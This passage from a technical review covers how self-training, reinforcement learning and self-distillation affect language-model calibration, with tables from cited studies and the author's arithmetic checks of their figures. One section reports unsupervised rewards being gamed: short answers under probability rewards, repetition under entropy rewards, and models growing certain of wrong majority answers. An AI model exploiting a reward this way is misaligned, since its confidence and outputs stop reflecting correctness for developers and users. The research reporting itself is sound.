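| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
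| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

No method both kept the model calibrated and clearly improved its ranking. Focal loss and two samples per question raised AUROC significantly but made the model underconfident. Focal loss may have helped only because it amounts to less training, since its AUROC was not significantly above the 0.721 of the model trained on half its answers. Reference answers had the largest side effect. They lowered the uncorrected ECE by 0.072, but they would have made an initially calibrated model far too underconfident.

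The last column shows a correction that needs no new labels. In each round, the researchers chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions equaled that of the calibrated starting model. For every method except label smoothing, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting the temperature on labeled answers. Entropy matching also lowered ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on reference answers.

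The correction gave an AUROC of 0.750 after focal loss and 0.699 after standard training. A developer can therefore keep the better ranking from focal loss and use the correction to remove most of the underconfidence. The remaining ECE of 0.094 is no better than that of standard training. These small differences in ECE mean little, because with 300 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance.

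Entropy matching assumes that the right amount of confidence stays the same. That was reasonable here, because accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 in every run. If training had raised accuracy by ten points, restoring the old entropy would have left the model underconfident by roughly that much. The method also needs labels once, to calibrate the starting model.

### Calibrating before, during or after self-improvement

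Some self-improvement methods revise answers without changing the weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two models answer MMLU questions, write feedback on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. They compared plain prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, and models fine-tuned to correct answers. The fine-tuning data came from another team's work, so unlike the five-round experiment, this one did not train models on their own answers.

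The models were a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise from round to round, and by the fifth round, high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first. With plain prompting, Llama 2 had its highest ECE and also became less accurate, so part of the rise in ECE could come from answers getting worse while confidence stayed the same. Fine-tuning improved Llama 2's accuracy and calibration but worsened both for the reasoning model.

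They then added a form of temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts the temperature for each task. They tested three schedules, applying it once before the revisions, after every round, or once at the end. In the abstract they recommend calibrating in every round, but in the conclusion they favor calibrating at the end, which gave by far the lowest ECE in their results. For Llama 2, the other two schedules led to a higher ECE than no calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence again and undoes the earlier correction.

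Newer models do not necessarily become more confident when they build on their own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) found in a small experiment that Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.032 over several turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change significantly. Gemini's expected calibration error stayed near 0.33 when it built on its earlier answers, but fell almost to zero when it answered repeatedly without them. The effects were largest on open-ended questions and close to zero on factual ones.

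### Training only on right answers

Developers often train only on answers that match an answer key. STaR, a well-known example, samples solutions to problems, keeps the right ones, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. The answer key adds information from outside the model, so accuracy can rise. With this filtering, the model also never trains on wrong solutions labeled as wrong.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes models overconfident. They add a second task to the training data, in which the model sees each of its solutions, right or wrong, and learns to predict whether it is correct. They trained models for three rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured P(True) on MATH and the easier GSM8K. The table shows ECE for the four larger models.

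| Model | MATH: before | STaR | EPICAR | GSM8K: before | STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.303 | 0.284 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.364 |

STaR clearly damaged calibration on MATH in only one of these models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The same training greatly improved that model's calibration on GSM8K. A general rise in confidence would explain both results. Before training, the model solved about 41% of the MATH problems and 85% of the GSM8K problems. At 85% accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.15 to the ECE, so most of the original GSM8K ECE of 0.364 must have come from underconfidence, which higher confidence would reduce.

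EPICAR lowered ECE on MATH compared with STaR in all four models, but it made the largest Qwen3 model much worse calibrated on GSM8K. That model answered 89% of GSM8K problems correctly, so at least 0.25 of its ECE of 0.364 was underconfidence. It had learned to judge its solutions on MATH, where about half of them were wrong, and this may have made it underconfident on problems it usually solved. Its AUROC on GSM8K was still higher than with STaR, at 0.722 compared with 0.678. For the two smallest models in the study, EPICAR gave a higher ECE on both datasets than no training.

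### Training only on confident answers

Without an answer key, a developer can use the model's own confidence to choose which answers to train it on. Image classification has long used related methods. In pseudo-labeling, a network trains on a few labeled images, predicts labels for many unlabeled ones and then trains on those predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which the network trains on its wrong predictions as if they were correct, becomes more confident in them and is then harder to correct.

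Their remedies made the labels less extreme. They used soft labels, which keep the network's full set of probabilities instead of only its top choice. Training on a soft label that matches the current prediction gives zero gradient, for the same reason that exact sampling does on average, but without the sampling noise. They also used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. With 4,000 labeled images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, mixup lowered the error rate from 11.4% to 7.2%. With only 500 labeled images, the error rate was still 32.1%, so they also included a minimum number of images with true labels in every training batch.

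More recent theory is more favorable to confidence filters. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that errors grow exponentially over rounds of recursive training unless there is enough real data, but that filtering a model's outputs by its internal confidence can prevent this even if all the training data is synthetic. As Sumit and colleagues describe the setting, the original model scores several candidate answers to each prompt and does not change between rounds.

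Sumit and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which kept the more confident half of each round's answers. Drift on the fixed test was +0.046, compared with −0.003 when training on a random half for the same number of steps. Entropy also fell faster, with 83.0% of it remaining after each round instead of 88.1%. The filtered run used one seed and one selection rule. It ranked answers to different questions against each other, which also removed the harder questions. The result therefore does not contradict the proof, which concerns a different filter and goal.

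The example with answers A and B shows how a filter can protect accuracy but not calibration. Suppose the original model scores the candidates, and the filter keeps only answers with a probability above 0.5. Only A passes, so the refitted model always answers A, and random drift can no longer move it to B. Always giving the top choice raises accuracy to 70% but confidence to 100%, so the model is no longer calibrated.

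Preventing collapse means preserving what a model can produce, or how well it performs, over many rounds. A model that has forgotten all but a few facts can still be perfectly calibrated if its confidence in every other answer is suitably low. In the five-round experiment, fine-tuning preserved accuracy but not calibration. Mixing in reference answers, a standard defense against collapse, caused the largest drift of any method tested with three seeds.

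A filter based on the model's own confidence also cannot show which confident answers are wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* instead uses an external verifier, either a human or a better model, and shows that the information it adds can prevent collapse during repeated retraining. According to Sumit and colleagues, the early gains in that work level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

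## Rewards and distillation on a model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on answers it has just sampled, but it gives each answer a reward and makes highly rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. The effect on the model's confidence depends on the source of the reward, which can be an answer key or the model's own certainty. On-policy distillation trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the solution, without using a reward.

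### Why a reward for right answers favors certainty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, for example by comparing its final number with an answer key. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to a question and scores each one relative to the group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

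If six of eight responses are right, each right one scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers the probability of the rest.

The expected accuracy on a question is the total probability of all correct responses. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this is linear in those probabilities, so keeping some probability on a second choice never increases expected accuracy. As in Wagner and Abend's coin example, a model that is 60% sure of an answer gets the highest expected reward by always giving that answer. The reward therefore pushes agreement among samples to 100%, although only 60% of the answers are correct.

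Ma and colleagues go further, stating that any optimal solution puts all probability on a single response. Their detailed proof supports only the weaker claim that all distributions over right responses are equally good, including those that put all probability on one response. Training can still push the model toward a single response. In a simple model with one logit per response, the expected update to each logit is proportional to p × (reward − accuracy), where p is the response's probability. If two right responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.4, the updates are proportional to 0.16, 0.08 and −0.24. The more common right response's logit rises twice as much as the other's, so the gap between them widens.

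Certainty does no harm on a question that the model always gets right. But Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty spreads to other questions, because a model's logits change smoothly between similar inputs while the correctness of its answers can change abruptly.

### Lower calibration error but worse ranking

Ma and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which they trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

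| Training | Confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Before GRPO | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both scores after GRPO because accuracy rose by 11 points, although the paper describes the effect as a degeneration of calibration. Discrimination got worse, and after training the model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Illusion of Certainty* also reports a lower ECE after GRPO. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 74.5% and its ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.169.

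Ma and colleagues also report that average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. These levels don't fit their reported accuracy of 42.5% and ECE of 0.370. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which would be at least 0.55 with confidence above 0.98.

They also prove that, for an overconfident model, the training direction that raises accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Right responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more common raises average confidence, which was already too high. But the proof leaves out the effect of the accuracy gain on calibration. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Shifting one percentage point of probability from wrong to right responses raises average confidence by 0.1 points and accuracy by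 1 point, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by 0.9 points. Such a shift can't widen the gap, because the average confidences of right and wrong responses can't differ by more than 1. Overconfidence can grow only if training also raises the confidence of individual responses. This happens if the confidence score is the response's own probability, which GRPO raises directly.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

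Ma and colleagues propose a method called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), in which the model writes its answer and then states its confidence. The tokens of the answer earn a reward only for being right, and the tokens of the confidence earn a separate reward of

−|confidence − target|, with target = ½ × accuracy of the group + ½ × outcome of this response.

If six of eight responses are right, the target confidence is 0.875 for each right response and 0.375 for each wrong one. The targets average 0.75 across all eight responses, which matches the success rate, and training on them still teaches the model to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

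The absolute difference is a questionable penalty because it favors the median target over the mean. If the model cannot tell which of its eight responses are right, it gets the highest reward by always stating 0.875. The paper's proof that the best confidence equals the success rate assumes a different kind of penalty, such as the Brier score.

DCPO nevertheless outperformed RLCR, an earlier method that adds a Brier penalty to a single reward for the whole response. On the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, so the separation accounts for much of the benefit. Using only the group's accuracy as the target gave an ECE of 0.209. Using only the response's own outcome gave an ECE of 0.138 but lowered accuracy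 by two points.

DCPO left more calibration error on hard problems. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on AIME 2024, it reduced the ECE from 0.731 to 0.367. The model solved only 5% of these problems, so nearly all of the remaining error was overconfidence.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

A developer can also correct a model's confidence after reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. They trained it further in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence as the chosen option's share of the total probability of all options. For other tasks, they used a form of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

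| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The abstract says that GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization) degraded the reliability of confidence, but only DPO lowered AUROC. Both methods lowered ECE, though much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

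The detailed results for trivia questions show the effect of GRPO more clearly. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The table shows average confidence and accuracy for four of these groups, numbered from the least confident.

| Group | Before | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.977, 34.3% right | 0.000, 30.2% right | 0.312, 23.3% right |
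| 5th | 1.000, 45.4% right | 0.011, 44.4% right | 0.457, 44.0% right |
| 6th | 1.000, 59.5% right | 0.959, 66.6% right | 0.644, 63.8% right |
| 7th | 1.000, 73.8% right | 1.000, 79.5% right | 0.784, 81.3% right |

The GRPO training included self-evaluation, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The best strategy under this reward is to say "No" if the answer is less than 50% likely to be right and "Yes" otherwise. After GRPO, confidence jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 near the 50% threshold. The verdicts improved, but the confidence no longer showed how close each decision was.

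Supervised fine-tuning succeeded with training data that included the model's own right and wrong solutions, each labeled correct or incorrect, so log loss trained the confidence score directly. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training data. The result therefore does not show that supervised fine-tuning in general restores calibration.

Better calibration also made confidence more useful for deciding when to search for documents. Before fine-tuning, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%. Searching on 58% of the questions after fine-tuning gave 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

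### Rewards for certainty and agreement

If no answer key is available, a developer can reward the model for being certain or for agreeing with itself.

RENT, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy:

reward = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where T is the number of tokens in the response and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t.

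Intuitor's reward is self-certainty, the score Kang and colleagues used to choose among finished answers. Self-certainty is higher when the model's predicted token probabilities are further from uniform.

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) samples N responses and rewards agreement with the majority:

reward = 1 if the response's final answer is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

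Prabhudesai and colleagues compared these rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also tested a reward for putting the answer in the required format, and a random reward of 0 or 1.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
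| TTRL | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% |
| Intuitor | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% |
| RENT | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

RENT raised average accuracy by 7.5 points, but the format reward alone raised it by 2.5, so about a third of the gain may not reflect better reasoning. RENT's lead over Intuitor on AIME is about two of the 30 problems. Except on GSM8K, the researchers trained on the test questions, but without using the answers. On GSM8K's separate test questions, RENT added only half a point for this model. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% for the format reward.

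Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to miscalibration and shared errors. This can happen, for example, when the majority answer is wrong.

### When the majority answer is wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what the majority-vote reward does to a single question. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, with a strength of β. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best new probability is

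p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full round of optimization multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers 20% of the time. With β = 1, the odds of that wrong answer grow by a factor of about 2.72 per round.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
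|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The model still samples the right answer in the early rounds, but that answer receives no reward. If the 45% answer had been right, accuracy would have risen from 45% to 99% by the same calculation. The final confidence is the same in both cases, so it no longer indicates which majority answers are right.

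He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 in this way if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its probability. A real training step moves the model only part of the way to p′. On the training questions, this convergence makes a single response about as accurate as a majority vote of the original model, but it also makes the model fully confident in every answer.

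He et al. also tested a related reward, based on the log-probability of the sampled tokens, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

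When He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the majority-vote reward at first worked at least as well as an answer key. Later, agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

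Five rewards failed in different ways:

- **Majority vote and self-certainty** were the most stable. Accuracy declined slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- **The probability of the whole response** led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Ten tokens at 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.35, but 200 tokens at 0.99 have only 0.13.
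- **Two rewards averaged over tokens**, RENT's entropy reward and the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, led to repetition. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats lowers the average to 0.11 without improving the answer.

The number of training problems mattered more than the choice of reward. In 600-step runs with the majority-vote reward, the model collapsed with all three random seeds when it trained on 512 problems, but with none when it trained on 32. Training on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition also remained stable, and accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024. Small training sets may explain why RENT did well in its original tests, several of which used fewer than 100 problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and found that training on 512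 problems moved it about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32.

Calibration can worsen even when benchmark accuracy does not fall. He and colleagues selected 32 training problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority answer was right on one or two of these problems at a few early steps and on none after step 100, while agreement among the model's answers kept rising. The model was becoming almost certain of answers that were all wrong, but its accuracy on two other mathematics benchmarks improved. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed a calibration error that was nearly the worst possible.

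The time until collapse also depends on the model. He et al. counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards matched the answer key. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with an answer key, which suggests their initial confidence was better aligned with correctness.

Using the model's own verdict on each answer as the reward was more stable on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution is easier than finding one. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just above 60% to over 80%. The corresponding base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

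### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation gives the model feedback on every token. A model, the student, answers a question x. A copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the question together with extra information z, such as a worked solution. The student's answer y stays fixed, and training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions at each token:

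loss = Σ_t KL(student's prediction given x and y so far ‖ teacher's prediction given x, z and y so far).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's and teacher's predictions are equal. In this direction it is large when the student gives probability to tokens that have very low probability under the teacher. *The Illusion of Certainty* studies two versions. SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) gives the teacher a solution from the dataset, and SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) gives it a successful response from the student's current batch.

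In these experiments each response ends with a stated confidence, so the student learns to imitate the teacher's confidence as well as its reasoning. Suppose the student solves a problem in four of ten attempts, while the teacher, which is given the solution, succeeds every time. The teacher's confidence should be 1.0, but the student's should be 0.4 because it has to answer without the solution.

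The paper proves that the student can't match the teacher's confidence exactly, because that confidence depends on information the student doesn't have, and that the best estimate from the question alone is the student's own success rate. This requires the extra information to be neutral evidence about the student's answer. An answer key used only for grading would qualify. With it, the teacher's confidence would be 1 for the four right answers and 0 for the six wrong ones, which averages to 0.4, the student's success rate.

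Developers choose the solutions shown to the teacher because they help it succeed, so the teacher's average success rate is higher than the student's. In the SDFT prompts, the example solution ended with a confidence of 1.0, which the teacher could copy. Seeing a solution also makes the teacher's predictions less varied, so a student that imitates them becomes lower in entropy without gaining the knowledge that justified the teacher's certainty.

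### Higher confidence, smaller gap

*The Illusion of Certainty* states that distillation made overconfidence systematically worse, but in its main results the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) shrank in every case, even though stated confidence rose. The table gives average confidence, then the gap in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
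| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897, +58.7 | 0.972, +48.1 | 0.935, +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971, +32.4 | 0.996, +32.0 | 0.973, +31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831, +49.3 | 0.882, +43.0 | 0.949, +31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911, +36.7 | 0.981, +30.5 | 0.985, +30.5 |

The gap shrank because accuracy rose more than confidence. With SDPO, for example, Qwen's accuracy on science questions rose from 31.0% to 80.6%. Confidence still moved toward 1, as the argument about the wrong target predicts, but better accuracy can hide this.

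The claim holds when the gain in accuracy is small or absent. After SDFT on tool use, both models became more overconfident on the science questions, which cover chemistry. Qwen's gap between confidence and accuracy widened slightly, from 58.8 to 59.4 points. Olmo's widened from 49.3 to 57.4 points, because its accuracy fell by about one point while its confidence rose from 0.831 to 0.903.

High confidence can also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper measures how often a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, without the half credit that AUROC gives for ties. After SDFT on tool use, this share fell from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen, which gave nearly every answer the same confidence after training. But it rose from 0.351 to 0.503 for Olmo.

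### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The paper's remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), changes only the confidence that the student learns to state. For each question, the student writes eight responses without seeing the solution, and a program grades them. If three are right, CaOPD replaces the stated confidence with 0.375, both in the student's response and in the solution shown to the teacher. Distillation then proceeds as before. The training targets for the reasoning stay almost the same, because the reasoning comes before the confidence in each response. CaOPD re-estimates the success rate during training, because it changes as the student improves.

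| Model and task | SDFT | CaOPD with SDFT | SDPO | CaOPD with SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science: accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science: ECE | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use: accuracy | 67.6% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use: ECE | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science: accuracy | 45.2% | 44.8% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
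| Olmo-3-7B, science: ECE | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use: accuracy | 67.6% | 72.1% | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use: ECE | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.314 | 0.180 |

CaOPD lowered ECE in all eight comparisons with little or no loss of accuracy. The apparent accuracy gains on tool use are weak evidence of improvement. The SDFT accuracies there are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test of 68 tasks, so Qwen's three-point gain would mean two more tasks solved. An ECE calculated from so few answers is also imprecise.

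The new target sometimes overcorrected. With SDFT, Qwen's average confidence on science questions fell to 0.382, almost 12 points below its accuracy. Olmo, however, remained overconfident in all four cases, by 8 to 23 points. Because the method gives all responses to a question the same target, it can teach the student which questions are hard, but not which of its answers to a given question is right. To teach that distinction, DCPO includes the outcome of the individual response in its target.

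CaOPD can also work without a program that grades the responses. In this version, the teacher answers with the solution in view, and the target is the share of the student's responses that agree with the teacher's answer. If all eight student responses contain the same mistake and the teacher's answer is right, the target is 0, whereas a majority vote would reward the mistake. For Qwen with SDFT, this version gave an ECE of 0.271 on science questions and 0.240 on tool use, close to the results with graded responses.

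The improvement carried over only partly to another task. After training on tool use, Qwen had an ECE of 0.358 on the science questions with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT, while Olmo had 0.371 and 0.574. But Qwen's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no more often after CaOPD than after SDFT. Further CaOPD training on the science questions lowered the ECE to 0.126 for Qwen and 0.147 for Olmo.

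## Measuring and correcting calibration on the outputs actually used

CaOPD lowered calibration error much more on some answers than on others, so anyone evaluating such a correction has to decide which answers to test it on. A fixed set of answers and the model's own answers serve different purposes.

### Fixed answers and the model's own answers

On a fixed set of answers, every scoring method rates the same right and wrong answers, so any difference between two methods comes from their scores. People also check each answer only once and can reuse the labels after every retraining, which reduces labeling work and keeps the labels stable.

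Users see the answers that the current model generates with the product's prompts and sampling settings, and a self-training loop uses those answers too. Only a test on the model's own answers includes the mistakes it currently makes. Such a test requires new labels for each new version of the model, and a change in expected calibration error (ECE) between versions can come from the confidence scores, the answers or both.

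A developer can separate these causes by keeping the old answers and having the retrained model rate them too. Suppose a model's P(True) has an ECE of 0.05 on its own answers before retraining. After retraining, the ECE is 0.08 on the new answers but 0.12 on the old ones. Retraining raised the error by 0.07 on the same answers, and the change in answers then lowered it by 0.04. This comparison is easy with P(True) or a probe, since either can rate any answer. If the model states its confidence at the end of a response, the tester has to insert the old answer and let the new model continue from there.

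### Methods tested on different answers

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces companion confidence calibration (CoCal). While GRPO trains a model to solve mathematics problems, a small separate network learns to predict from the model's activations whether each response is right. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B.

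| Confidence score | Whose responses | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCal | GRPO model | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| Agreement among ten samples | GRPO model | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| P(True) | GRPO model | 63.8% | 0.343 | 0.859 |
| Stated, without confidence training | GRPO model, asked to add a confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| RLCR | RLCR model | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
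| DCPO | DCPO model | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |

CoCal, agreement and P(True) rated identical responses, so their results are directly comparable. RLCR and DCPO train a model to state its confidence, so Ni and colleagues tested each on the responses of the model it trained. The table therefore shows that the complete system with CoCal was more accurate and better calibrated on average, but not that CoCal would give better scores than RLCR for the same responses.

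The difference in responses can matter more than the difference in scores. On AIME 2025, RLCR had an ECE of 0.050 and CoCal 0.147, but the RLCR model solved 28.3% of the problems and the GRPO model 34.7%. A constant confidence of 0.3 would have an ECE of 0.017 on the RLCR model's responses and 0.047 on the GRPO model's.

Ni and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which CoCal rated the responses of the DCPO and RLCR models. CoCal had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than DCPO's stated confidence at all three training stages they checked. It also did better than RLCR on both measures at the earliest stage, but the later results were mixed, so its advantage over RLCR as a scoring method is less certain than it appears from the table.

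Missing scores can also distort a comparison. Ni and colleagues count responses without a valid confidence score when computing accuracy but exclude them from ECE and AUROC. For stated confidence on MATH500, they report an accuracy of 85.2%, an average confidence of 0.997 and an ECE of 0.059. If all three figures covered the same responses, the ECE would be at least 0.997 − 0.852 = 0.145. The responses with valid scores must therefore have an accuracy of at least 93.8%, so at least 9% of all responses had no valid score.

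### A measurement protocol

The following steps avoid these problems when a developer tests a model on its own outputs.

1. Fix the prompts and sampling settings. The questions should resemble those of real users, and the chat template, temperature, top-p and length limit should match the product's.
2. Sample several answers to each question and keep them all, including those that reach the length limit or lack a confidence score. Decide beforehand how to count missing scores, for example as 0.5.
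3. Judge whether each answer is right, and have people check a random sample of the verdicts at each level of confidence.
4. Measure calibration on all sampled answers, then again on the answers that remain after any vote, threshold or best-of-N selection. A selection-aware calibrator needs labels for the selected answers anyway.
5. Report accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC beside ECE, and compare them with a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy. If the system chooses among answers to one question, report discrimination within questions as well.
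6. Estimate the uncertainty of the results by resampling whole questions, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent tests.
7. Repeat the test with new samples after each training round. Scoring the old answers again shows how much of any change comes from the scores.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) made this repetition part of training in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers open-ended prompts and predicts how GPT-5.4, as a judge, will rate each answer on five qualities, such as helpfulness. In each training cycle, reinforcement learning first improves the answers and predictions together. The researchers then fine-tune the model on only the prediction tokens, using the judge's ratings of its latest answers. Without this second phase in every cycle, the predictions would gradually come to describe answers the model no longer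 writes.

After 15 cycles on 160 distinct examples, the match between predicted and actual ratings on one benchmark rose from 0.517 to 0.609, where 1 is a perfect match. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 31 times as many examples, reached 0.547. These figures measure agreement with a judge, so their reliability depends on the quality of the judge's ratings.

### How a judge's errors distort calibration

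Suppose an automatic judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy in a confidence bin is p, the judge's verdicts give

apparent accuracy = a·p + b·(1 − p).

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, a true accuracy of 0.9 appears as 0.865 and one of 0.2 appears as 0.27. A perfectly calibrated score would therefore look overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. A developer who recalibrated the score on these verdicts would make it miscalibrated.

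Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. If people check enough of its verdicts to estimate a and b, the developer can recover the true accuracy as (apparent accuracy − b)/(a − b). The estimates should be separate for each confidence bin, because a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. For example, if 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and the judge accepts all the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the apparent accuracy is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. This matches the model's confidence, so the model looks calibrated when it is overconfident.

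Zhang and colleagues had the answers rated again by two judges that were not used in training, and the improvement remained. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only GPT-5.4's preferences, but this check can't detect mistakes that all three judges share.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), trains a model's stated confidence on its own answers. If S is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

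Y − (S − Y)².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

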